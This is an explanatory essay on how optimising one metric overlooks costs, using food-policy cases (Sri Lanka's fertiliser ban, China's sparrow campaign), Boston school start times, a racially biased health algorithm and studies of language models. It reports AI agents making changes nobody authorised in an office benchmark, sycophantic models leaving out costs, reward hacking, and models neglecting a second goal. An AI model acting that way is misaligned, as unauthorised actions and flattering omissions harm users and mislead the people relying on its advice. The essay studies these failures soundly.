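The 2025 edition covers some subjects that its predecessor left out. *The EAT–Lancet Commission on healthy, sustainable, and just food systems* (2025) lists food justice among its new subjects, and Fruitnet's *Influential publication underlines the importance of plant-rich diets* reports the edition's finding that 32% of workers in food systems earn less than a living wage. The British Dietetic Association's *The 2025 EAT-Lancet Commission Report* (2025) describes the recommended diets as culturally adaptable. The new edition also calls for combining measures, such as subsidies for fruit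 and vegetables and taxes on unhealthy foods, according to Rural 21's *New report on healthy, sustainable and just food systems*.

The subsidies would lower the largest part of the cost that Hirvonen and colleagues calculated. The taxes would raise the price of what many poor households now eat, so whether such a household gains depends on the size of the subsidies and the taxes.

### Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban

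In April 2021, Sri Lanka's president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, announced a ban on chemical fertiliser imports, which became law on 6 May. In his 2019 election manifesto he had promised food free of harmful chemicals, and he wanted the whole country to farm organically within one season.

One official reason for Sri Lanka's forced switch to organic farming was a form of chronic kidney disease of unknown cause that was common among rice farmers. Mongabay's *How Sri Lanka's forced organic transition crippled its tea industry* (2022) reports that supporters of organic farming blamed the disease on heavy use of chemical fertiliser. Many of them pointed to North Central Province, which had the most cases and was one of the main rice-growing regions. That overlap is weak evidence, because rice farmers in one province have much else in common, including their water.

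However, health may not have been the main motive for the ban. *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2023) gives a shortage of foreign currency as the most pressing reason, since the country was spending about $400 million a year on imported fertiliser. *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems* (Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu, 2021) also calls foreign exchange the prime motive. The ban is therefore a mixed case, in which a health argument supported a plan the government had financial reasons to want.

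The Sri Lankan government had plenty of warning that harvests would fall. In May 2021, *The ban overkill*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), forecast lower production of every crop, including rice and tea. In a July survey described in bdnews24's *Sri Lanka's plunge into organic farming brings disaster*, 85% of farmers expected smaller harvests. A US Department of Agriculture report, quoted by S&P Global (2022), put possible losses at 33% for rice and 35% for tea. The actual losses were 32% for rice and 18% for tea, according to the International Water Management Institute (IWMI).

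Ghose and colleagues measured the effects with customs records, government statistics and satellite images of rice fields. Within four months, fertiliser imports fell by 99%. Rice yields in the main growing season then fell by more than 30%, according to both official figures and satellite estimates. The area under rice did not change, so reduced planting can't explain the fall. Exports by the firms most dependent on fertiliser fell by 33% compared with those of other firms.

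Ghose and colleagues built a model of Sri Lanka's agriculture and trade to estimate the effect on incomes. On average, people lost the equivalent of 1.5% of their income. Farmers lost between 4% and 8%, depending on where they lived, while workers, who could move more easily into other industries, lost at most 3.2%. The Sunday Observer's *The fertiliser ban that went awry* reports that some farmers interviewed in August 2022 had cut their spending on food, and others had stopped farming for sale and begun growing food for their own families. Those interviews are anecdotal, but they suggest how a loss of several per cent can affect a household with little to spare.

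The ban also failed to save foreign currency. In the model, it reduced spending on fertiliser imports by $11.5 million and agricultural exports by $137.7 million, so about $12 in exports was lost for every dollar saved on imports. Mongabay puts the tea sector's losses alone at more than $425 million. The figures measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that the existence of a loss is better established than its size.

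The model may underestimate the losses. It represents the ban as a rise in the price of fertiliser that halves farmers' use of it, and yields then fall by between 1.3% for groundnuts and 14.3% for potatoes. Measured rice yields fell by more than twice the potato figure, possibly because many farmers could not get usable fertiliser at the right time at any price. Ghose and colleagues note that organic fertiliser was scarce and expensive, and that some farmers bought poor-quality supplies on the black market.

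Food prices are harder to attribute to the ban. They rose sharply in September 2021, a few months after it began, and annual food inflation reached about 94% by August 2022, according to GKToday's *FAO/WFP Crop and Food Security Assessment Mission (CFSAM) report*, a summary of a United Nations assessment. But the country had other economic problems. The pandemic had cut its income from tourism, the rupee lost nearly 45% of its value against the dollar during 2022, and the war in Ukraine helped push world fertiliser prices to record levels. The World Food Programme's *Food crisis in Sri Lanka likely to worsen amid poor agricultural production* (2022) attributes shortages of food, fuel and medicine to the wider economic crisis, and the fertiliser ban doesn't explain the shortage of medicine.

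After heavy protests by farmers, the government lifted the last of the import bans in November 2021, but fertiliser remained scarce because the country could no longer afford much of it. The 2022 rice harvest was forecast at 3 million tonnes, 42% less than the year before, according to Sri Lanka Brief.

The government seems to have made two mistakes. It gave too little weight to farmers' incomes, an omitted cost, and it believed that organic fertiliser could replace the chemical kind. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* examined how much organic material the country had or could produce, and found that it could not have met the needs of the main crops in any scenario it considered. Adding farm incomes to the objective would not have been enough if the forecast of next year's harvest had still been wrong. The ban lasted about seven months, which was too short to show whether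 the health argument about kidney disease was right.

### China's campaign against sparrows

A much larger disaster followed China's Four Pests Campaign, which began in 1958 and aimed to improve public health and harvests. The government targeted flies, mosquitoes and rats because they spread disease, and sparrows because they eat grain. People destroyed nests, broke eggs, and banged pots and pans to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that people killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

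Biologists had objected that sparrows also eat the insects that attack crops. Insects can make up 70–80% of young sparrows' diet in spring and summer. China's leader, Mao Zedong, went ahead even after Zhu Xi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reminded him that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744 and had ended up importing them after pest outbreaks.

Dead sparrows were easy to count, and newspapers published provincial totals. But the count was a poor proxy for the harvest, because sparrows eat crop-damaging insects as well as grain. Package D does at least improve health, whereas the sparrow campaign damaged the harvest it was meant to protect, so even a planner who cared only about grain would have wanted to stop the campaign.

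Frank and colleagues had to estimate where sparrows had lived, since nobody monitored their numbers in the 1950s. They used modern birdwatching records to identify the climates and soils that suit sparrows, and scored each county on how well it suited them. They then compared harvests in high-scoring and low-scoring counties before and after the campaign began, a method called difference-in-differences. If the harvests followed similar paths until 1958 and then diverged, the killing of the sparrows is a likely cause. The harvest figures cover 610 rural counties and come from local histories published in the 1990s, which were under less political pressure than the official statistics of the famine years.

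Between 1958 and 1961, a county one standard deviation higher on the sparrow score lost an extra 5.3% of its rice output and 8.7% of its wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did not suffer in the same way, and their output later rose in the counties that suited sparrows. This pattern is consistent with insects eating the crops.

Frank and colleagues scale their results up to the whole country and estimate that the loss of the sparrows accounts for 19.6% of the fall in crop output during the Great Famine of 1959–61. They attribute nearly two million deaths to this loss, about 6.5% of the famine's total.

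Those deaths also depended on a second policy. The state took a quota of grain from each county, and it raised the quotas in the counties where the loss of sparrows had hurt harvests most, probably because officials expected those harvests to improve. The extra deaths were concentrated in 1960, when these counties had to give up an especially large share of their crop. Frank and colleagues doubt that killing the sparrows alone would have had such effects.

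The estimate of two million deaths is rougher than the estimate for crops because it assumes that deaths rise in proportion to a county's sparrow score. Frank and colleagues find a clear increase in the score's effect on death rates in 1960, but the average effect from 1958 to 1961 is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. There are no systematic records of the insect outbreaks. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's drive to collectivise farming and expand industry, also disrupted agriculture in those years. Frank and colleagues check whether steel production, farm machinery and other parts of that programme could explain the pattern, and conclude that they could not.

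Mao called off the killing of sparrows in March 1960, after the Academy of Sciences sent him a report on what the birds eat. Bedbugs replaced sparrows on the list of pests, and the campaign against the other pests continued. But China had hardly any sparrows left by then and reportedly had to import 250,000 from the Soviet Union. Rice and wheat harvests in the worst-affected counties did not return to their earlier levels until about 1964 or 1965.

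### From human plans to AI advice

No AI recommended either plan, but both are still useful evidence of what happens after a government adopts a bad recommendation, because a tea grower without fertiliser loses the same income whether an official or an AI drafted the ban.

These two cases are much weaker evidence about how often AI advice would go wrong. They are well known because they ended in disaster, and a list of disasters leaves out the health measures that worked or did only slight harm.

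An AI system might have done better than either government. The warnings about fertiliser were public, and a language model with access to them could have included them in its advice to the president. But if it had been instructed only to reduce kidney disease, the warnings would not have changed its recommendation, as with the ministry's system. Researchers have to test present systems to find out whether they behave like this.

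Better advice might not have been enough, since both governments had good advice and rejected it. A VoxDev article about the sparrow study says that the campaign's apparent logic "was not irrational on its face" and blames a failure to anticipate second-order effects, along with a style of government that overrides scientific consensus. As late as 1960, Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was claiming that crop yields were growing steadily and that the campaign's success was clear. The officials who decide whether to follow an AI system's advice usually have political reputations to protect, even though the system doesn't.

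### Tobacco growers, Arctic hunters and Indian snacks

In Sri Lanka and China, the people who bore the costs lived under the government that imposed them, but many of those who bear the costs of reducing smoking live abroad. Malawi has long depended on tobacco as its main export, and many of its small farmers grow it. If people in richer countries smoke less, their governments record fewer deaths, but their health statistics don't include the growers who lose sales. Even the ministry's full table would leave these growers out, because it covers only jobs lost at home.

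Malawi is also one of the ten countries where Hirvonen and colleagues found that the reference diet cost more than the average income. If tobacco earnings fell and nothing replaced them, that diet would be even less affordable. This is a reason to include the growers in the calculation and perhaps pay some of them to change crops, but not a good reason to keep people smoking, since tobacco kills its users in Malawi too. The growers should also have more time to adapt than Sri Lanka's farmers did, because smoking tends to decline over decades.

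Economic statistics rarely record the loss of customs. In parts of the Arctic, health authorities have advised people, especially pregnant women, to eat less of some traditional foods, such as certain whale and seal products, because they contain mercury and industrial pollutants. But these foods are also rich in nutrients, and hunting and sharing them is an important part of Inuit life. The shop-bought food that replaces them is often expensive, highly processed and less nutritious. A metric that recorded only the mercury in people's blood would show an improvement, even if their diets had become worse in other ways and fewer children were learning to hunt.

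India had a milder dispute in 2025, when its health ministry encouraged workplaces to put up "oil and sugar boards" showing how much fat and sugar common foods contain. News reports said that the ministry had ordered warning labels for samosas, jalebis and other popular snacks, and many people took this as an attack on Indian food. The ministry called the reports misleading. It said that the boards were general advice about hidden fat and excess sugar, and that it had not told street vendors to label anything or singled out Indian snacks. If so, the boards did very little harm to custom, because anyone could read one and still buy a samosa, a choice that Package D would take away.

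### What present diets already cost

Leaving diets unchanged also has costs, most of them just as easy to overlook. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization has estimated that the world's food systems have hidden costs, meaning costs not included in the price of food, of more than $10 trillion a year. The largest part is productivity lost to diseases linked to unhealthy diets. The total depends heavily on how economists price illness and environmental damage, but the costs would still be large even if the estimate were several times too high.

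Food production causes about 30% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and billions of people still lack access to a healthy diet, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *EAT-Lancet report* (2025). The institute says the EAT-Lancet Commission's diet could cut food-related emissions by more than half. The change could also save trillions of dollars, according to Glasser's *Landmark study recommends 'Planetary Health Diet' for saving lives and the planet* (2025).

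A metric that counts only deaths leaves out these benefits as well as the costs. If the invented ministry added emissions to its table, Package D would probably look better, because it bans meat. If the ministry added the income that people lose when they fall ill, all four packages would look better. Counting what was omitted can therefore strengthen the case for a drastic plan, and adding only the costs would bias the table towards doing nothing.

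If the ministry spent two years studying all four packages and adopted none in the meantime, about 8,000 people would die whom the salt limits and tobacco tax in Package A could have saved. It could instead adopt Package B now, which would eliminate 10,000 jobs but avert 6,000 deaths a year, and investigate the canteens and the bans in the meantime. Delaying those measures would then result in at most 3,000 preventable deaths a year.

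## Do today's AI systems overlook such costs?

One objection to the ministry example is that no current language model (an AI system that learns to write from vast amounts of text) would make such a crude mistake. The text it learned from includes plenty about butchers, slaughterhouses and what happened when governments banned alcohol. If an official asked for a plan to cut deaths from heart disease, the model would probably suggest something close to Package B. If asked about Package D, it would usually warn about job losses, as some developers' written rules for their models would require.

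The objection is right about the knowledge these models contain. But a system built around such a model can still recommend D if it ranks the plans without using the model's knowledge of their costs.

### Knowing about a cost and being scored on it

Suppose the ministry replaces its four packages with 30 separate measures, each of which it can adopt or reject. That makes more than a billion possible plans. A program searches through them, uses a language model to estimate how many deaths each promising plan would prevent, and chooses the plan with the highest estimate. The model may even add a warning that a plan would close every slaughterhouse in the country, but the program compares only the numbers, so the warning has no effect on which plan it chooses.

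A system that was scored on jobs and lacked only the fact about slaughterhouses would probably drop D once someone supplied that fact, but the search program would keep D.

An official can similarly narrow a chatbot's task by telling it to minimise deaths and consider nothing else. The chatbot might comply, comply with a warning, or question the instruction, depending on its training, which also relied on scores.

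Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, hypothesise that such scores fail in training because they compress many human concerns into one number. On this account, very different outputs receive the same score, and strong optimisation pushes the model towards outputs that score well but that people would dislike. One fault they discuss is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A sycophantic adviser might well leave out the butchers if the minister seemed interested only in deaths.

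### Boston's school timetable

In 2017, before language models were in common use, families in Boston objected to plans produced by a computer search over school policies. The city's school district had held a competition to redesign its bus routes, won by Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their program also produced a new timetable of school start times. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the program could sort through 10¹²⁰ options in about half an hour.

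The district wanted high schools to start later so teenagers could sleep longer. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reports that officials said they had to start elementary schools earlier to keep transport costs down.

This objective was much broader than the ministry's, covering the needs of disabled students and fairness between racial groups as well as sleep and cost. Under the old timetable, only 39% of white students started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most desirable time, yet they were the only racial group for whom it was the most common start time. The new timetable would have given about 54% of students in each major racial group a start in that hour.

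But the plan would have changed 84% of start times, and some children would have had to be at school at 7:15 instead of 9:30. Some families with children at different schools faced three bus schedules. Parents expected to pay for more after-school care, and some teenagers would have finished too late for their jobs. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and a group of parents called it "an assault on working families", according to CBS News' *Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests*.

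The superintendent withdrew the new start times on 22 December 2017, the same month the district released them. In a letter to families, quoted by GBH, he wrote that the shifts had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

The cost of after-school care is a clear externality, because starting elementary schools earlier saved the district money on buses and left parents to pay for the extra hours. The disruption is closer to an omitted cost. The district surely knew that parents have jobs and routines, but the optimiser gave too little weight to keeping start times as they were. The Regulatory Review suggests that the MIT team could have rerun the program with more weight on stability, though the result would have been less equal.

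Officials' lack of information also played a part. The district's consultation reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings, but it hadn't effectively explained how the new times would change children's days, so officials learned how much families minded only after publishing the timetable.

By withdrawing the plan, the district gave up as much as $15 million in further savings and the fairer distribution of start times. It kept the new bus routes, which eliminated nearly 50 old ones and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. The MIT team noticed that most of the critics came from wealthier parts of the city, and the protest may have mainly protected families who already had good start times. But two civil rights organisations also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households would find it harder to adjust.

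Boston's families were able to stop the plan partly because they could compare their children's old and new start times months before the change. Many of the people who would lose their jobs under Package D would have no such warning. Slaughterhouse workers would understand the threat at once, but drivers who deliver to restaurants might not realise that their jobs were at risk.

### A poor stand-in for health need

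American health systems use prediction software to choose which patients with complex needs should get extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm of this kind, which predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Health systems treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was.

Spending was a poor stand-in for need because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Kusner and Loftus attribute the lower spending to systemic racism, which had made it harder for Black patients to get treatment. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7%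 to 46.5%.

This failure differs from omitting a cost. Suppose two patients are equally ill with diabetes and heart failure, but one received $9,000 of care last year and the other $5,000. An algorithm that predicts spending will probably rank the first patient as needier. The health system wants to help the sickest people, and the algorithm misidentifies them. If its makers replace spending with a good measure of illness, the algorithm will serve that aim better without anyone adding a new one.

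The ministry counts deaths accurately, but a less careful ministry could have both problems. If it counted only deaths in hospitals, it would underestimate the need in villages where people die at home. Including those deaths would help the villages but not the butchers.

Both kinds of fault can go unnoticed because the results look good on some measures. The algorithm's predictions looked good by some measures of accuracy, and D looks good to anyone who counts only deaths.

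In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues cited industry estimates that health-scoring tools of this kind covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Health systems and insurers used them to help plan care for large populations by selecting patients for existing programmes. Choosing a country's food laws is a much larger task, so the figure is poor evidence of how many governments use AI to do this.

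### Side effects in office work

More recent evidence comes from language-model *agents*, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a test that checks whether an agent does what its user asked and whether it changes anything the user did not authorise.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests AI agents on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has permitted. The scoring program records every change the agent makes, excludes the permitted ones and trivial bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read, and counts the rest as "collateral damage".

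In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint in the inbox. A separate system contains an internal ticket about the same fault. Four of the 11 models replied correctly, then commented on the ticket without being asked.

The 11 models each attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs. They met the goal in 89.2% of runs and caused collateral damage in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% caused collateral damage.

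That last figure needs care because 45 of the 201 tasks were deliberately ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The models had instructions to ask which one, and any change they made before asking counted as damage. But these tasks had no further goal, so the scoring program counted the goal as met in every run. The table separates the ambiguous tasks from the rest, using figures calculated from the published counts.

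| | Ambiguous tasks | Clear tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 495 | 1,716 |
| Runs that met the goal | 495 | 1,477 |
| Damage in runs that met the goal | 192 (38.8%) | 60 (4.1%) |
| Damage in runs that missed the goal | none possible | 85 of 239 (36%) |

Most of the damage in "successful" runs therefore came from models that guessed when they should have asked. On clear tasks, damage was about nine times as common when the model failed as when it succeeded. Package D is different because its success causes the damage. The closest match to the ministry's problem is the 60 runs that succeeded on clear tasks but caused damage, and these were fairly rare.

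The models also differed greatly in how often they caused damage, even when their success rates were similar. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 caused damage in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

On 115 of the harder tasks, instructing GPT-5.4 to stop and check before certain changes cut its rate of damage from 18.3% to 5.2%, but also reduced the share of goals it met from 95.7% to 79.1%.

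SABENCH counts changes the user did not authorise as damage, so much of this damage may be harmless. An extra comment on an internal ticket could even be useful. About half of the runs with damage had effects visible outside the organisation, such as an email to a client. Three people judged 106 of the possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28, so what a user has authorised is often debatable even in an office.

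The boundary is much harder to draw for a national policy. A user can list the emails an agent may send, but a ministry can't list every change that a food law may cause, and almost any law will cause some changes that nobody requested. *Task Success Is Not Enough* warns against extrapolating its rates to other domains. The models also weren't instructed to maximise a number, so the test doesn't show how they would behave if a ministry gave them that instruction.

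Damage was about twice as common when the task involved linked records, such as a series of meetings or a ticket connected to an email, as when the records were more separate. This suggests a reason for caution about policy, because jobs, farms and diets are linked far more tightly than the records in an inbox. However, the groups of tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the links caused the damage.

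### Losing sight of a second goal

The ministry might hope to solve its problem by telling a language model about jobs as well as deaths. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models keep two stated goals in balance over a long run.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose used four simple environments, in which a model reads some numbers, replies with its next action as one or two numbers, and then sees the result. In one, the model has to keep two quantities close to their targets while both drift at random, much as a body regulates its temperature and water. In another, it divides up to ten units between two goals at each step, and further units bring less reward the more a goal has already received. Of the other two, one has a single target and the other has a food supply that regrows. The researchers ran each environment ten times per model, with 100 steps per run.

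The models usually managed a single target but had trouble with two. In one run with two targets, GPT-4o mini began to increase its consumption of one quantity by five units at a time. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units in a single step, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. The model continued even though its input included both the growing error and the reward for each action.

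Claude 3.5 Haiku's allocations became unbalanced in a different way in the environment with ten units to divide. It began by splitting the units fairly evenly, shifted towards the first goal after a few steps, and gave that goal all the units from step 11. The run ended with totals of 1,076 for the first goal and 154 for the second.

When returns diminish, neglecting one goal lowers the total value. Suppose the value of each goal is the square root of the units it receives. Giving all ten units to one goal is worth about 3.2, while giving five to each of two goals is worth about 4.5. If each goal's value equalled the units it received, both divisions would be worth 10, and neglecting one goal would make no difference to the total. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that training teaches models to add up goals in this second way. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that a model starts copying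 its own recent answers and gets stuck in a pattern.

If copying is the main cause, the result is less relevant to a ministry that asks for one plan than to one that lets an agent adjust taxes every week for two years. The task of typing pairs of numbers a hundred times is also unusual, and little in it indicates that people's livelihoods are at stake.

An explicit hint to balance the goals improved performance notably, but it didn't always work. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini gave everything to the second goal from step 6 on.

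It is hard to judge from *BioBlue* how common these failures were. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe them as frequent, but they show selected examples and give no total scores, and in some runs the models succeeded to the end. The paper's summary of the two-target results says the models neglected the other goal. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a LessWrong post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta say this happened only "sometimes". Both models were small ones from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since. Newer models may do much better.

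Even so, the experiments point to a further problem for the ministry. In both two-goal environments, the neglected goal was part of the task from the start. Naming a cost in the instructions therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep taking it into account.

### Language models as policy advisers

Officials are more likely to use a language model to draft text than to choose laws. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes four uses in policymaking: collecting material, interpreting it, combining it and drafting text. It rates drafting as perhaps the models' strongest use. All four could reveal omitted costs. A model that reads thousands of public comments might find the butchers' letters when officials would have run out of time.

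The quality of the model's advice about those costs depends on what it knows, and on this point the objection at the start of this section is weaker than it looks. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on the effects of policies, using cases from published research in economics and social science. The models systematically failed when the true effect was counter-intuitive. A model should therefore recognise that a meat ban would affect slaughterhouse jobs, but some links are harder to see, as when China's government in 1958 did not realise that killing sparrows could lead to the loss of the rice harvest. A model today would probably know about that case because it is famous, but it could not rely on historical accounts to identify an effect that has not yet been documented.

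Models may also have too little information about how institutions work. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared recommendations on Chinese social security from human researchers with those from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. It found that the models could propose ambitious designs but tended to overlook whether anyone could carry them out. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company developed, gave more feasible recommendations than GPT-4o and took more account of local conditions. The study suggests that regional training data explains the difference, but with only two models there could be many other reasons. Its method also could not measure how far the models fell short of the human researchers.

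Local knowledge matters especially for customs. A model can infer from general economics that a ban will destroy some jobs, but not which dish a family cooks at a funeral. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) points out that nearly all earlier research on models as political advisers used English and centred on the United States. It compares models' reasoning about real Romanian bills with the official explanations of them, partly because Romania is much less well represented in training data. A small country's food customs are probably even less well represented.

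Some researchers have already used a language model in a policy search. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, the model rewrites a scenario to include a set of policies and then evaluates the result. Each run covers one type of impact and one set of weights, takes a couple of days and costs $60 to $180. Researchers rather than policymakers tested the method as a proof of concept, and they want future versions to use an expert panel to assess costs for the people concerned.

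These studies compare models' advice with expert opinion, official reasoning or published findings. They don't test whether a model mentions the losers when nobody asks about them, or whether it stops doing so when told to optimise one number, and these questions matter more to the ministry. Researchers could ask many models for a plan against the three diseases, first in open terms and then with an instruction only to minimise deaths. They would need to record both the plan each model recommends and the costs it mentions. A model might rank Package D first and describe all 400,000 lost jobs accurately, but only in its last paragraph, which an official who trusted the model might not read.

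## How does an impact assessment find and value the omitted costs?

To learn a plan's costs before adopting it, officials can order an *impact assessment*, a structured study of how a decision is likely to affect people, the economy and the environment. The practice spread after 1970, when the United States began to require studies of the environmental effects of major federal projects. Some governments also require assessments of AI systems, but the ministry needs one for a food policy, and the procedure is much the same whether an AI system or a person proposed the policy.

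Suppose the ministry wants to choose between Package B, the taxes, and Package C, the canteens. An impact assessment of the two has seven steps: screening, scoping, tracing causal pathways, estimating the size of each effect, showing who bears the cost, reporting, and monitoring after adoption.

### Deciding what to study

*Screening* determines whether a plan needs a full assessment. In the 1990s, US federal agencies had to prepare an economic analysis for every rule estimated to cost more than $100 million a year (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*). If each lost job costs $60,000 a year, B costs $600 million in jobs alone and C costs $1.2 billion, so both would need an analysis by that standard. A dollar threshold works less well for customs, because a ban on one festival dish might cost the economy almost nothing and still upset much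 of the country.

During *scoping*, the assessors decide which effects to study, for which people and over how many years. Any effect they do not list at this stage will be missing from every later step.

Health economists have a checklist for this step, the *impact inventory*. It comes from the Second Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine, a group of specialists who revised the standards for studies that compare the cost of a treatment or health programme with the health it produces. In *Recommendations for Conduct, Methodological Practices, and Reporting of Cost-effectiveness Analyses*, Sanders, Neumann and colleagues (2016) summarise the panel's advice, which includes doing each study twice, once counting only health effects and medical costs, and once from a *societal perspective*, which counts all costs and health effects regardless of who bears them. The inventory is a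 table that lists the possible effects by sector and records which of the two analyses includes each one.

A shortened inventory for the two packages might look like this. The entries are as invented as the country.

| Sector | Package B | Package C |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 6,000 deaths averted a year | 8,800 deaths averted a year |
| Medical costs | Less treatment now, more care in the added years of life | The same, on a larger scale |
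| Unpaid work at home | Little change | Millions of hours of cooking saved |
| Paid work | 10,000 jobs lost | 20,000 jobs lost |
| Criminal justice | Smuggled tobacco and alcohol | Smuggled tobacco and alcohol, unlicensed food stalls |
| Environment | Less land under sugar | Perhaps less wasted food |
| Other | 600,000 households give up customary food | 3.8 million households give up customary food |

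The panel's template also has rows for education, housing and social services, but none for culture. Customary food would have to go under "Other (specify)", so it appears only if someone thinks to add it. The template has a row for unpaid household production, with examples that include preparing food, cooking and cleaning up. An analyst who filled in every named row and left "Other" blank would therefore count the time families save in the kitchen as a benefit of C, but omit the loss of their customary meals.

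Analysts often leave out much more than that. Sanders and colleagues cite a survey of 1,163 cost-effectiveness studies published up to 2005, of which only 341 (29%) took a societal perspective. Even studies that claimed to take one often omitted the time of patients and carers, or effects on sectors such as education. The panel therefore wants analysts to complete the inventory even when they study only the health sector, and to briefly explain anything they exclude. The ministry would therefore have to give a written reason for excluding the food of 3.8 million households.

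### From causes to numbers

The assessors next trace how each effect would come about. Under B, a sugar tax makes soft drinks more expensive, people buy fewer of them, bottling plants lay off workers, and the shops near those plants lose customers. But people who give up soft drinks spend the money on something else, which creates work elsewhere, and the government can spend the tax revenue. Under C, most families stop shopping for dinner, so market stalls close. A family happy to eat in the canteen on weekdays may then be unable to buy the ingredients for a wedding, and children who never see a dish cooked don't learn to cook it. Officials who asked only whether C forbids cooking at home would miss both effects.

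To estimate an effect, the assessors compare the country under the plan with a *baseline*, the country as it would be without the plan. A simple before-and-after comparison would include changes that would have happened anyway. If smoking is already in decline, some tobacco workers will lose their jobs whatever the ministry does, and those losses shouldn't be attributed to B. Harrington and colleagues call the construction of baselines one of the hardest and most contentious parts of the job, since nobody can observe the country both with and without the plan. The assessors have to model both cases before adoption, and they still have to model the case without the plan afterwards.

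Job losses are especially easy to misjudge because the number changes over time. The 10,000 jobs lost under B are the initial loss. Suppose half of those workers find similar jobs within a year and nine-tenths within five years. The loss is then up to 10,000 jobs in the first year but only 1,000 by the sixth. Multiplying the first figure by the number of years the taxes last would greatly overstate the cost, while using only the last figure would leave out the earlier years, when thousands more workers had not yet found similar jobs.

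How quickly people recover depends on how many are looking for work at once, and where. A country can absorb 10,000 bottling workers spread over 50 towns more easily than 400,000 butchers, farmers and brewers who all lose their jobs in the same month. Similarly, in Ghose and colleagues' model of Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban, workers who could change industries lost less than farmers did. Employment figures can also understate the loss. A butcher who earned $60,000 and becomes a driver on $45,000 is back at work but still loses $15,000 a year.

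### Who bears the cost?

A total cost can look modest even when a few people bear nearly all of it. If 4,000 of B's 10,000 lost jobs are in one town with a sugar refinery, that town faces a disaster that the national figure doesn't show. An assessment should therefore break down each effect by region, income, occupation, and anything else that separates winners from losers.

Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, describes the American acid rain programme, which limited tonnes of sulphur dioxide and allowed power stations to trade permits to emit it. A tonne counted the same wherever it came down, although the harm depended heavily on location. Chan and colleagues compared the actual pattern of emissions in 2002 with a pattern without trading. They found that trading had increased that year's health damage by several billion dollars, because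 permits had moved from power stations west of the Mississippi to stations in the east, where more people breathed the fumes.

Sanders and colleagues recommend that assessors report the consequences separately for each sector as well as giving one or more summary figures, partly because economists have no widely agreed way to value some of the broader effects. The assessors should state what each summary figure includes. The most useful thing the ministry's assessors could do is show how the recommendation would change under other assumptions.

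Monitoring starts when the plan does, so the ministry should decide beforehand what it will count, how often, and which results would make it stop the plan. This matters more for C than for B, because a government can quickly repeal a sugar tax, but closing the canteens would not bring back the market stalls.

### Turning the effects into dollars

The ministry still has to compare deaths with jobs. A *cost-benefit analysis* does this by putting a dollar value on both. Suppose, using invented figures, that the assessors value each death averted at $2 million and each job lost at $60,000 a year.

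Economists usually obtain the first kind of price from what people will pay to reduce a small risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $200 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

| Package | Value of deaths averted | Cost of jobs lost | Net value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8.0 billion | $0.12 billion | $7.88 billion |
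| B | $12.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $11.4 billion |
| C | $17.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $16.4 billion |
| D | $18.0 billion | $24.0 billion | −$6.0 billion |

D, which the original metric ranked first, is now worse than doing nothing. Pricing a single omitted cost was enough to reject it.

The size of D's loss depends on the assumption that every lost job stays lost. If three-quarters of the workers displaced under each package eventually found equally good jobs, D would be worth $12 billion a year, slightly more than B but still much less than C. D would be worth more than C only if over 98% of displaced workers found such jobs, so the ministry can rule D out without knowing much about how its labour market works.

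The price of a death averted is the same whether the death is postponed from 85 to 86 or from 45 to 80. Sanders and colleagues' panel instead measures health in *quality-adjusted life-years*, where a year in full health counts as one and a year in poor health as a fraction of one. If the canteens mainly helped the very old and the tobacco tax mainly helped the middle-aged, this measure would narrow C's lead.

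On these figures, the ministry should adopt C. But the assessment values customary food at zero, which repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose each household that has to give up its customary food suffers a loss worth a fixed amount a year.

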